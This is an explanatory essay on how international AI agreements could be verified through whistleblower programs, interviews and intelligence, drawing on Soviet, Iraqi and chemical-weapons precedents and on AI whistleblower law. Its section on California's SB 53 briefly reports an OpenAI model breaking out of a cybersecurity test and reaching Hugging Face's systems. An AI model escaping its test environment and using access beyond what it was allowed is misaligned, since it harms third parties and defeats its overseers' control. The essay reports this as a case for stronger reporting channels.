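# Whistleblowers, interviews and inspectors in verifying international AI agreements

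## Who would know of a violation, and how likely they are to reveal it

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep its rules. No international agreement to limit AI development is in force, but researchers have begun to work out how states could verify one. Part of their work covers employees who report a violation, staff who answer an inspector's questions, and sources whom a foreign intelligence service recruits inside a secret project.

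A state that limits its own AI development while a competitor continues in secret may fall behind and gain little safety. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may therefore refuse to limit themselves at all unless they can check on one another. The verifier is the state or international body that does the checking, and the inspected party is the state, together with its companies, whose compliance is in question. The inspected party would typically declare its chips, data centers, training runs and models, and the verifier would test those declarations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for detection that is early as well as reliable, so that the verifier learns of a violation before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. Insiders sometimes take years to come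 forward, which makes this standard hard for them to meet.

Wasil and colleagues concentrate on training runs (the long computations that produce AI models) larger than the rules permit, and on data centers that break the rules on size or location. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization in Berkeley that wants to halt progress toward AI far beyond human ability, would also restrict research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), proposes a treaty under which states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in a computation), approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence or undermines verification.

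Satellites can detect a large building and its waste heat, and devices attached to AI chips could record what the chips compute. But a satellite image does not show which model a data center is training, and a monitoring device works only on chips the verifier has already found.

Forbidden research is harder still to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis by a MIRI colleague, Peter Barnett, of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of them took less computing power than eight H100s, a high-end Nvidia chip, can supply. The draft treaty would let people keep up to sixteen such chips together outside monitored facilities, so a good deal of forbidden research would fit under the limit. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small, but the people doing the research would know about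 it.

### Where the proposals put insiders

Wasil and colleagues sort their ten verification methods mainly by whose permission the verifier needs. They list whistleblowers under national technical means, the monitoring a state can do on its own, along with satellites, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. An engineer can contact a foreign government without asking anybody. They put interviews under inspections of AI developers, because an inspector needs the host state's permission to enter. But they concede that a determined government could physically or digitally cut employees off from the verifier. The remedy they suggest, regular conversations in person, would also need the host state's permission, so the two categories overlap.

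Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could establish compliance by itself if fully built. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use devices attached from outside, and three use people. The three that use people, called personnel-based verification, are whistleblower programs (formal arrangements that let insiders report violations and protect or reward those who do), interviews, in which staff may unintentionally reveal a violation, and national intelligence activities. All three rely on the difficulty of getting a large group to collude without a leak.

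National intelligence fits the label least well, since it includes hacking and intercepted communications as well as human sources. A major advantage is that it can work without the inspected party's cooperation. Baker and colleagues would leave it to national agencies because states have spent decades building their services, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from them, and an international agency that spied would expose its members to new risks. A state with weak services could rely on a stronger state's, trusting, for example, that the United States and China would watch each other for their own reasons. However, outsiders cannot easily check what an intelligence service reports.

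Scher suggests that intelligence services also track money and hiring, and notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START barred the parties from interfering with each other's monitoring. But AI research seems harder to detect than past weapons programs, because chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips.

The proposals differ most on how well insiders would expose violations. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective any of the three personnel layers would be. Whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices take part in a violation or knowingly help to hide it, and on how loyal they are, while interviews depend on how well they lie. Scher and Thiergart (2024) sound more confident in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They expect whistleblower programs and interviews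 to be effective, rate both as highly feasible, and estimate that setting them up would take less than a year.

The timetable is hardly in dispute, since Baker and colleagues also consider whistleblower programs ready to implement. But the timetable covers only how soon a verifier could have a program running, and a program can be running while no one reports on a well-guarded project. Scher and Thiergart cite two reasons to expect such programs to be effective: precedent, and the flexibility of insiders, who can report on loosely worded safety commitments that no instrument could measure. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of their work describes whistleblower programs more mildly, as a source of additional verification.

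How much verifiers would need whistleblowers depends on what other methods they have. Under the MIRI draft, verifiers would check the training limits mainly by locating and monitoring chips, and whistleblowers would be one of many sources on where hidden chips are. For the research restrictions, Scher and colleagues name interviews and whistleblowers first. Scher's later catalog of 28 mechanisms for verifying such restrictions lists whistleblowers first for covert projects, and Scher judges that they and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective methods. For companies that have declared themselves, Scher prefers automated review of code and of how AI models are used. The strongest claims for insiders thus concern the violations that instruments are worst at catching. This is a good reason to want insiders' help, but it isn't evidence that they would report a violation.

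### Who would know

Baker and colleagues consider three kinds of violation and list the staff who would have information about each.

| Violation | Staff who would have information |
|---|---|
| A false declaration about an AI model or its use | Researchers and engineers on the declared project; officials and managers who order or coordinate the deception; specialists who fool the monitoring devices |
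| Hidden use of a known computing cluster | Researchers and engineers on the hidden project, or on an honest project altered to cover for it; officials and managers; specialists who fool the devices; staff who run or oversee the cluster |
| A hidden data center | Researchers and engineers; officials and managers; people who divert chips or break their locks; construction, maintenance and security crews; suppliers of chips, energy and equipment; cluster designers; finance, procurement and legal staff |

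More people would know of a violation that requires more physical work. A company that lies about a model's test results may need to involve only the team that tested it and their managers, while a state that builds a secret data center also has to trust electricians and purchasing clerks.

Efforts to hide a violation create more witnesses, so personnel-based verification also protects the technical layers of verification. Defeating a monitoring device at the hardware level would probably require hardware security researchers, and there are not many. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe has at least 200 serious ones. A verifier might identify most of the leading researchers and give each a chance to report. Many people at a chip manufacturer would by default learn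 of a secret design change, because the process requires several layers of approval. Even an undersea data center, hidden from satellites, might require one of the few companies that know how to build one.

People can have evidence of a violation without recognizing it. An electrician may know that a building exists but not that the government never declared it. A state can deliberately make such ignorance more common through compartmentalization, which means dividing the work so that few people know enough to recognize a violation. Baker and colleagues partly address this problem by noting that an employee who suspects nothing may still know a fact that contradicts a declaration, and that a verifier could uncover it by asking the right question. They acknowledge that a state with enough compartmentalization and enough loyal staff might still get every accomplice to lie.

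Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed publicly for three older AI models. OpenAI's GPT-4 had 287 contributors, 85 of them core. Meta's Llama 3 had 529, with 222 core, and Google DeepMind's Gemini had 1,254, with 712 core. The companies define a contributor differently. The lists also probably leave out many possible witnesses, such as data center crews, suppliers and product staff, and the GPT-4 figures exclude Microsoft, which managed the infrastructure.

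For a secret project, these figures may instead overstate how many people would know. These companies were racing to build a product and had little reason to keep the team small, but Wasil and colleagues name secrecy and a minimal organization as the ways to evade whistleblowers. A violator would still have to recruit from a limited pool. Scher estimates that the people relevant to frontier AI development number in the tens of thousands worldwide, which at least limits the group that a verifier would want to hear from.

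### From head counts to odds

If each of N accomplices has the same chance p of revealing the violation over its whole course, and each decides independently, then all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N, and at least one talks with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The values of p below are illustrative, not measured.

| Accomplices | Detection if p = 1% | Detection if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
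| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 85 (GPT-4's core contributors) | 57% | 8% |
| 287 (all GPT-4 contributors) | 94% | 25% |
| 1,254 (all Gemini contributors) | over 99.9% | 71% |

If N people know of a violation and each has probability p of revealing it, the chance of detection is roughly N times p, as long as that product is small. A government that makes its staff ten times less likely to talk therefore cancels the effect of having ten times as many staff.

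Past leaks suggest what p might be in practice. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) fits a similar model to three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program; the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis; and unsound forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumes that the chance of a leak had reached at least one half by the time each secret broke, and solves for the rate per person. The results range from about 4 in a million per person per year for PRISM (30,000 people, six years) to 245 in a million for the FBI (500 people, six years). *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a reader's comment on the journal's website, objects to how Grimes treats groups that change in size, but accepts the results for groups of fixed size.

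A violation known to 287 accomplices would have about a 7% chance of exposure within a year at the FBI rate, and about 0.1% at the PRISM rate. Both chances are low, and a violation could be complete before they had grown much, because the large-scale computing that Baker and colleagues want to oversee takes thousands of chips but only several months.

Grimes meant the rates as lower bounds, though. The PRISM figure counts the agency's entire staff, but far fewer people can have known of the program, so the rate among those who knew was higher. An AI agreement could also raise the rate by offering insiders protection and money for coming forward. On the other hand, all three secrets in the sample were exposed, and including secrets that never were would lower the estimate.

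The formula's weakest assumption is that people decide independently whether to reveal a violation. A government that plans to break a treaty will choose its accomplices for loyalty and then watch them. The same vetting and fear affect everyone involved, so if one person stays silent, the others are more likely to as well.

Suppose there is an even chance that the vetting works perfectly and nobody will ever talk, and an even chance that it fails and each person talks with probability 1%. The average accomplice then has a 0.5% chance of talking. If 287 accomplices decided independently at that rate, the verifier would have a 76% chance of hearing from at least one. Because they all share the same vetting, the chance is 47%, and adding more accomplices cannot raise it above 50%. The dispute over effectiveness is about whether a state can reliably select and control a few hundred specialists.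 Someone who thinks it can should expect little from whistleblowers, however long the contributor lists are.

### A secret that held: Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons program shows that a violation can involve many people and still go years without a defector. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. In 1973 and 1974, according to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999), its leadership set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian biotechnology organization that developed and produced them. Biopreparat had 52 sites and probably employed at least 50,000 people at its height. The first defector from the program to reach the West was Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, in 1989. Western governments already had suspicions, but the effort he described was ten times larger than American or British intelligence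 had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Even Grimes's lowest leak rate implies a much earlier leak. With 50,000 people, the first would come after about five years on average, and the chance of one within fifteen years would be roughly 94%. Working backwards from fifteen years and 50,000 people gives a rate of about one in a million per person per year, a quarter of the PRISM figure. This estimate is crude, because the workforce was smaller in the early years and some sites were workshops and garages whose staff may have understood little. It still suggests that a determined state can push p far below 0.1%.

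*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) explains how the Soviet authorities kept the program secret. They compartmentalized all their classified programs to an extreme degree, and this one more than most. Access required a special clearance, and even Biopreparat's managers did not learn of decisions made at the top. The authorities classified the program more highly than the nuclear one because a treaty was about to make it illegal.

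Former scientists from the secret laboratories also recalled compulsory briefings at which the KGB, the security service, told them that the United States was doing the same work and that the Soviet Union had to keep up. Some found this crude, but those who believed it saw their work as part of a race rather than as wrongdoing they should report. A secret AI project could easily tell its staff the same thing about a rival.

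Despite the compartmentalization, military scientists told Biopreparat colleagues things they should not have, both at work and in relaxed moments. Some of what historians know comes from those conversations. But for years, none of this information reached a foreign government in a conclusive form.

Western governments were partly at fault. Davis describes how they had closed intelligence desks and cut budgets after 1972. In 1979, despite an anthrax release at the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, a senior British official called the biological weapons threat nebulous. One defector's report did not settle the matter. A British and American team first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, more than a year after Pasechnik's defection. A second senior defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, followed in 1992, and as late as 1993 the two governments were openly challenging Russia over a program they believed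 was continuing. A British newspaper named Pasechnik only in 1994, as Zilinskas noted in an earlier article. The formula counts the first report as detection, but in this case several years of argument followed that report.

How much of this carries over to AI is debatable. The convention was weak on verification, and its members had nothing like the programs now under discussion, which would include regular access to staff and rewards for reports. Biopreparat is therefore evidence of what insiders do when a closed state controls them and nobody has made it easy to talk. It is a reason not to count on a large workforce alone to expose a violation. It doesn't show whether a formal program would have brought someone like Pasechnik forward in 1979 instead of 1989.

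### What automation would change

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems could take over much of the engineering and research, which would leave fewer people who could reveal a violation. If each accomplice has a 1% chance of revealing it (p = 1%), cutting the number of accomplices from 287 to 20 lowers the chance of detection from 94% to 18%.

Scher reports that, as of June 2026, the leading companies were working to automate their own engineers and researchers, but people were still important to the process. Scher expects this to change substantially within several years. By the time an agreement takes effect, AI systems may do much, perhaps all, of AI research. Most secret research would then no longer need experts as well as chips, only chips.

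Baker and colleagues offer two replies. First, some people would still be involved: leaders, the crews who build and maintain data centers, and those who oversee AI systems in use, especially if the rules require human oversight. Second, states could require developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with a violation and to try to report it. A violator could remove or omit this training, but doing so would also require people, who might reveal the violation.

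This second reply is weak. If the job takes one trusted engineer, it adds only one to N. The training may also fail. Scher and Thiergart considered a similar rule, that AI models must not help to break treaties. They thought it was probably feasible for 2024 models after a few years of work, but might be extremely difficult for much more capable systems. They estimated that the work for those systems would take between one and a hundred years, and put a question mark on the estimate.

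Automation helps the verifier in one way, because monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely, as Scher points out. But AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers, especially when they are small enough to run on consumer hardware.

Automation would also remove witnesses to restricted research before witnesses to hidden data centers. Builders, guards and suppliers would still know of a hidden data center, but few of them could say what research went on inside, and a project that fits on eight chips needs no builders. MIRI's draft agreement depends on witnesses most for its research restrictions.

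## Hearing from insiders: reporting channels and interviews

An employee who has decided to report a violation still needs a way to reach the verifier. Baker and colleagues point out that, besides punishing the employee, a state might block the message or alter it in transit to falsely reassure the verifier.

The usual tools for private communication do not solve this problem, because they protect a message only after it has left the computer. TLS encrypts traffic between a computer and a website, a VPN routes it through an intermediary, and Tor hides who is talking to whom. None of them helps someone who types under a video camera or on a machine that the security service has tampered with. Tor may still work for people nobody watches closely, which could include many of a supplier's staff.

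The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give the international body a confidential reporting channel, with the option of anonymity, and would have each state set up a domestic channel that connects to it. A domestic channel is useful when a company breaks the rules without its government's knowledge, but if the government itself is the violator, an employee who used that channel would be reporting the violation to the party responsible for it.

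### A building the verifier controls

Baker and colleagues propose in-person visits for staff who are closely watched. The inspected party would periodically send all its relevant employees to a building that the verifier physically secures, perhaps an office near their own. Because everyone goes, a visit would not mark anyone as an informer. The host state would have to tolerate a foreign-run office where its most knowledgeable engineers talk privately, and it would suspect the verifier of recruiting spies there.

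All visits would last the same amount of time. If the verifier kept one engineer for three hours and dismissed the others after twenty minutes, anyone watching the door could identify the witness. But a witness with a complicated story would get no more time than a colleague with nothing to say. The verifier would also have to be careful afterwards, because an inspection the next morning could expose the witness as surely as a long visit.

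Inside the building, employees would check what their employer has declared about the work they do. In the simplest version, the inspected party loads a personal computer with material such as training code and a record of how it divided computing power among projects. One representative from each side supervises, but neither can see the monitor or the keyboard. This assures the verifier that the employee has read the declaration, and the inspected party that the verifier has not. It also lets the employee react to the declaration without an official watching the screen.

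The verifier may take only a cryptographic hash from the computer, which is a short string calculated from the files that would come out differently if anyone had changed them. The verifier can compare hashes to check that the employee saw the same declaration that the state submitted elsewhere. However, a large AI model's files usually need a computing cluster, so they won't fit on the computer, and an engineer can read only a limited amount of code in a short visit. Both sides would also have to trust the machine.

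A state that wanted to cheat could keep the informed people at home and send others. To test the group, the verifier could look up visitors' publications and social media, ask them about things someone in their job should know, and compare the group's size with what is normal for such work. Baker and colleagues add that members of an incomplete or fake group could report the deception themselves, but a state would pick impostors for their loyalty, so they would be unlikely to do so. Comparing group sizes will also become less useful as AI systems take over engineering, because nobody will know how many engineers a normal project has.

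Checking a list of staff cannot reveal a team that was left off it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes this as an asymmetric burden of proof, in which a state can credibly explain what a given team does but can hardly demonstrate that no other team exists.

The visits are expensive when a supplier has many employees. TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, and AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, each have around 100,000. The table below assumes, for illustration, that each employee makes one half-hour visit every three months, and that one member of the verifier's staff can receive twelve visitors a day on 220 days a year.

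| Group | Visits per year | Verifier's staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 287 listed contributors | 1,148 | fewer than 1 |
| 5,000 researchers, an estimate by Scher and colleagues for all top AI companies | 20,000 | about 8 |
| One supplier with 100,000 employees | 400,000 | about 150 |

A small office could interview every researcher at the leading companies four times a year, but a single supplier has too many employees for it to do the same. Baker and colleagues would therefore send mainly the most relevant employees, and they accept that this could reduce coverage. It would mostly weaken the detection of hidden data centers, since suppliers' staff are among the people most likely to know about one.

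### Limits on what visitors may disclose

The two sides would also agree in advance on what the verifier may ask and what an employee may reveal. Under the terms Baker and colleagues suggest, an employee could describe a possible violation in general terms and say where to look for more evidence. Nobody could take away digital copies of models, data or code, except through technology that keeps their contents confidential.

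Fixed terms also let the inspected party check on the verifier. If the verifier pressed an engineer for trade secrets, the engineer could go back and tell the employer. This is a reasonable protection, but it gives the employer an excuse to question everyone who returns from the building. A security officer who may ask what the verifier wanted to know can easily go on to ask what the employee disclosed.

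Harack and colleagues consider how little information such a program could pass on. In the extreme case, each visitor to a neutral facility would transmit a single bit, yes or no, and the facility would add up the answers and give both sides the total. This would protect secrets almost perfectly, but the total would be hard to interpret.

Suppose that 300 people visit, and that each has a 0.5% chance of reporting a violation by mistake or out of spite. If the state is complying, the verifier should expect 1.5 false alarms per round, and the chance of at least one is 78%. Suppose instead that 20 of the 300 know of a real violation and that each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The expected number of reports rises only to 2.4. The verifier could not tell from one round of visits which situation it was in, and would have to ask for details, as Baker and colleagues would allow.

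Harack and colleagues doubt that any such program would work against a determined state. The state could hide the violation from everyone who takes part, choose participants for their loyalty, or threaten them and their families in private. Even an untrue threat might keep employees quiet if they believe that their government's spies will learn what the verifier knows, or that the government will punish the whole group if anyone talks. Harack and colleagues conclude that whistleblower systems can help in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not with militaries or secret government projects.

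The visits do address blocked and altered messages, the problem Baker and colleagues designed them for, but equal visiting times do little about insiders' fear or loyalty.

### Learning from people who do not mean to tell

An interview may expose a violation even if nobody wants to report one. Interviewees can agree on a false story, but each must keep it consistent with the declarations and with everyone else's answers. An engineer describing a month's work, for example, might name a cluster that the declaration lists as idle for that month. If twenty people tell the same story, the verifier can compare 190 pairs of answers.

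Baker and colleagues would restrict interviews to a narrow, agreed list of questions, much like the one for whistleblowers. This protects secrets but also lets liars rehearse their answers. Wasil and colleagues instead propose semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares topics but can follow up on what people say. During visits to an AI developer, some inspectors would interview key staff about security concerns while others reviewed code.

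Follow-up questions are probably the best way to get past rehearsed answers. They are also the questions most likely to reveal a trade secret, so the inspected party will want few of them. The two sides could compromise by agreeing on the topics and leaving the wording open. But even a skilled interviewer would learn nothing if the developer had moved the forbidden work to an organization that never registered as an AI developer, an evasion that Wasil and colleagues list.

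In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) propose similar interviews within one country. A US government agency would interview researchers at the top three to five AI developers regularly, perhaps monthly. It would ask them about their systems' most impressive and most worrying abilities, how much AI was speeding up their research, and how their company handled safety. Interviewers in nuclear security and aviation already do comparable work.

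The proposal responds to a gap in reporting rules that the government has since revoked. Companies had to share the results of formal safety tests, but they did not have to tell anyone if staff noticed a dangerous ability during development, outside those tests. In one of the paper's scenarios, worried employees also do not know which official to contact. A monthly interview would solve both problems, and *AI Emergency Preparedness* also proposes a hotline whose staff could recognize an AI emergency.

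Domestic interviews would be easier than those under a treaty, because the interviewer's own government is not the suspect. Harack and colleagues think that when little is at stake, interviews across an organization could make a verifier fairly certain of compliance. When national security is at stake, they expect states to reject any interview system strong enough to work, for fear that staff might accidentally reveal secrets. Domestic interviews would give a government practice in asking the questions, but good results with cooperative employees would be weak evidence that the method works on people coached by a state.

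Better lie detectors would make interviews much harder to defeat, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because of their potential for abuse. A government could abuse a reliable lie detector to undermine verification, by asking every employee who came back from the verifier's building whether they had reported anything. Since the government would have access to its staff every day and the verifier would see them only a few times a year, the technology could well help a violator more than the verifier.

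### Private interviews in Iraq

The UN inspectors who went to Iraq in 2002 had about the strongest interview rights a verifier could ask for. *Resolution 1441*, which the UN Security Council adopted on 8 November 2002, let them speak in private to anyone they chose, inside or outside Iraq. They could help interviewees and their families travel abroad, and they alone decided whether Iraqi officials could attend the interviews. These rights belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dealt with nuclear weapons, and to UNMOVIC, a UN commission that dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

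Inspectors in Iraq found it much easier to enter buildings than to speak to people alone. By the end of February 2003, UNMOVIC (2003) had carried out more than 550 inspections without notice, and Iraq had nearly always let its teams in promptly. But on 25 January, according to a joint statement published by the IAEA (2003), two people refused to talk to UNMOVIC without a witness. The same day, an IAEA team went to a former nuclear site to question one person, who also declined to speak in private, so an Iraqi official sat in.

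Two days later, a man UNMOVIC had asked to interview came to a Baghdad hotel with an Iraqi official and would not talk without a witness. By 28 January, UNMOVIC had asked 16 people for private interviews, and according to that day's joint statement, none had taken place.

The first interviews without Iraqi witnesses followed in early February. On 7 February UNMOVIC spoke to a senior scientist for about four hours and a missile expert for about two and a half, according to another joint statement, and the IAEA questioned a chemical engineer. A month later Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that Iraq seemed to have encouraged interviewees not to ask for officials to be present, according to the British Iraq Inquiry. Blix also warned that undue influence was difficult to rule out inside Iraq, and said he meant to request interviews abroad. No interviews abroad had taken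 place when the UN withdrew its staff on 18 March, the day before the war began.

Inspectors held 14 of the 54 private interviews they requested, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. They carried out 968 site inspections between late November 2002 and mid-March 2003, but the private interviews all took place in the last few weeks of that period. The resolution bound the Iraqi government, but it could not force scientists to meet inspectors alone. More people agreed once their government seemed to want them to, which is a reason to doubt how freely they spoke.

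Public accounts give little detail about what the interviews yielded. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* mentions "a broad range of technical matters" in the engineer's case and "relevant issues" in the other two. Blix (2003) reported in June, in *Statement by UNMOVIC Executive Chair Hans Blix*, that the commission had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons programs. American-led investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles.

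Iraq is therefore a poor test of whether private interviews can expose a secret program, because it had no active one, but a better test of whether they can clear an innocent state. UNMOVIC had listed testimony from participants in past weapons work as evidence that could support Iraq's account, so Iraq stood to gain from witnesses the inspectors could believe. But a scientist who truthfully denied everything sounded the same as one who was afraid to talk. Refusing a private interview was just as ambiguous, since an interviewee with nothing to hide from the UN might still want an official present who could later vouch that the interviewee had not betrayed anyone.

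Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein had obstructed an earlier UN commission because he feared that foreign powers would use what it learned about his security services to attack him.

The way inspectors chose interviewees also made matters worse. They asked for particular people, so each person had to accept or refuse visibly. Under the procedure Baker and colleagues propose, the state would have to send all relevant staff routinely, so going to an interview alone would not look disloyal. This would probably have helped in Baghdad, though it would not have protected anyone whose family the government had threatened.

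### Officials in the room

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a much weaker right to interview people. Under its Verification Annex, they may interview site staff with representatives of the inspected state present, and may ask only for information they need for the inspection. The state can object to a question as irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists, the team puts the question in writing and the state replies. Inspectors can note any refusal in their report.

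Interviews of this kind can clear up what a piece of equipment is for or why a record has a gap, but hardly anyone would use one to accuse their own government. The officials also hear every answer, so they can prepare the next interviewee to match it. Still, 193 states have accepted the convention. Iraq, by contrast, accepted private interviews under the threat of invasion, and nobody could put similar pressure on the United States or China.

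The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is closer to the convention than to Resolution 1441. Its Article IX suggests that the United States and China interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work on neighboring ones. The researcher's home state may oversee the interview "to ensure no misconduct." Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA as a precedent, because its inspectors may interview operators when looking for undeclared nuclear material.

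Oversight of the interviews protects researchers from bullying and their employers from espionage, and it probably makes Article IX easier to accept. But it also means that a Chinese researcher would answer American questions in front of a Chinese official. The interviews might still reveal contradictions, especially if the interviewers questioned several people at the same time in separate rooms. A researcher who wanted to report a violation, however, would need the treaty's confidential channel, which offers no protected place to talk. The visits that Baker and colleagues describe would provide one, if states would accept them.

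### Interviews abroad

Harack and colleagues imagine staff traveling regularly to a neutral facility, where their own government could not listen in. Resolution 1441 allowed interviewees' families to travel with them, since a government can threaten relatives who stay behind. Both arrangements depend on the home state letting people leave.

China may be reluctant to do so. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they might disclose confidential information. Soon afterwards *The Information* reported that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek could no longer travel abroad freely. The United States has also restricted its own scientists' travel for reasons of national security, according to a history cited by Harack and colleagues.

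These restrictions suggest that a right to interview people "outside the country" would be worth little unless the treaty also required the home state to let specific people, listed by name or position, leave by a deadline. Otherwise a government could keep at home the few people who knew of a violation and cite a travel policy that predated the treaty. The restrictions do not show that China would break an AI agreement or refuse interviews under one.

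Staff can visit an office near their employer without exit permits, but the host state runs the local police and telephone network. A verifier could have all relevant staff make routine visits to a nearby office and interview a few of them abroad, chosen at random so that a trip would not mark anyone as a suspect or an informer.

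## Protecting people who report

Even after an engineer gets a message safely to the verifier, the employer may fire or sue them, and the government may bring charges. Article X of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains a detailed proposal for preventing this.

The article would protect anyone who, in good faith, gives credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. It lists employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and public officials, along with relatives and close associates who help with the report or face risk because of it. These are largely the people who would know of a hidden data center. States would have to prevent retaliation, which the draft defines broadly to include dismissal, blacklisting, canceled visas, criminal charges and violence. Non-disclosure agreements could not block a protected report. The verifier would reveal an informant's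 identity only when strictly necessary. Member states would offer informants and their families asylum, travel documents and help with transit.

A state that mistreated an informant would violate the agreement. The treaty's Executive Council could then demand more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, or call for sanctions. But the United States and China would be the council's first members, so if either jailed an informant, it would help judge its own case.

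The promise of confidentiality also conflicts with another paragraph of Article X, which requires the treaty's technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Read literally, this would send a Chinese engineer's report to Beijing with the engineer's name on it. The engineer could avoid this by staying anonymous or by reporting directly to the United States, which the draft also protects. A version of Article X on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, directs reports to an international agency and doesn't require it to pass everything on. Negotiators could drop the sharing requirement or exempt informants' identities from it.

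Arms control offers little precedent for protecting people who report violations. Scher and colleagues point out that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the IAEA's inspection system protects informants from their own government, which leaves them with whatever protection domestic law provides. The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons that lawyers, scientists and doctors drafted in 1997, would oblige individuals to report suspected violations and give them a right to protection if they did. States never adopted it, so the clause has not been tested.

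Asylum has more precedent. A US law of 1949 let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Programs of that size would probably suffice for AI, since Scher and colleagues think the people critical to frontier development number in the hundreds. They suggest the 1951 Refugee Convention as a legal basis, but it protects people with a "well-founded fear of being persecuted," and a government could say it was merely prosecuting a leak. States might therefore need to add AI whistleblowing as a ground for asylum.

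Leaving the country is the harder problem. The Soviet biologist Pasechnik defected during a trip to France, but safe-conduct papers from another state do not help an engineer whose own government forbids travel.

### The dispute over AI company employees

Most of the current debate concerns employees who want to warn their own government or the public about an AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), his refusal put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

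In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements that prevent criticism over risks, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

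The signatories also complained that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. Sayidali and colleagues give an example from 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. US government employees may report any "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but federal law generally protects private-sector workers only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, with New York as the exception.

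An AI treaty would narrow this gap. States would have to outlaw the training runs and research that the treaty forbids, so someone who reported a secret run would be reporting an illegal act. The gap would remain for dangers the negotiators had not foreseen. Article X partly covers these, because it protects reports of any activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction.

Even a broad law helps only if employees can show why they lost their jobs. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, an allegation she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and colleagues with concerns may decide not to report them.

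### Laws in force and proposed

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. If a catastrophic risk breaks no law, SB 53 protects only reports from "covered employees," those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The risk must be of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

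The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* supports extending protection to reports about more than illegal acts, but finds the law's limits hard to apply. A court could read "covered employee" to include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. An employee would have to estimate the death toll of a new kind of accident before knowing whether the law applied. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, a trivial sum for a business with over $500 million in revenue. Employees can also sue, and the burden of proof can then shift to the employer, which helps with disputes like the one over the OpenAI executive.

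An earlier version of the bill covered contractors as well as employees, according to a California Legislature analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments for narrowing who was eligible. Letters that the San Francisco Public Press obtained show that opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions. The office of Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, did not say who asked for the changes. "Illusion" is too strong a word for the part of the law that covers violations, since every employee can use it. The criticism is fairer for catastrophic risks and for contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models for dangerous behavior.

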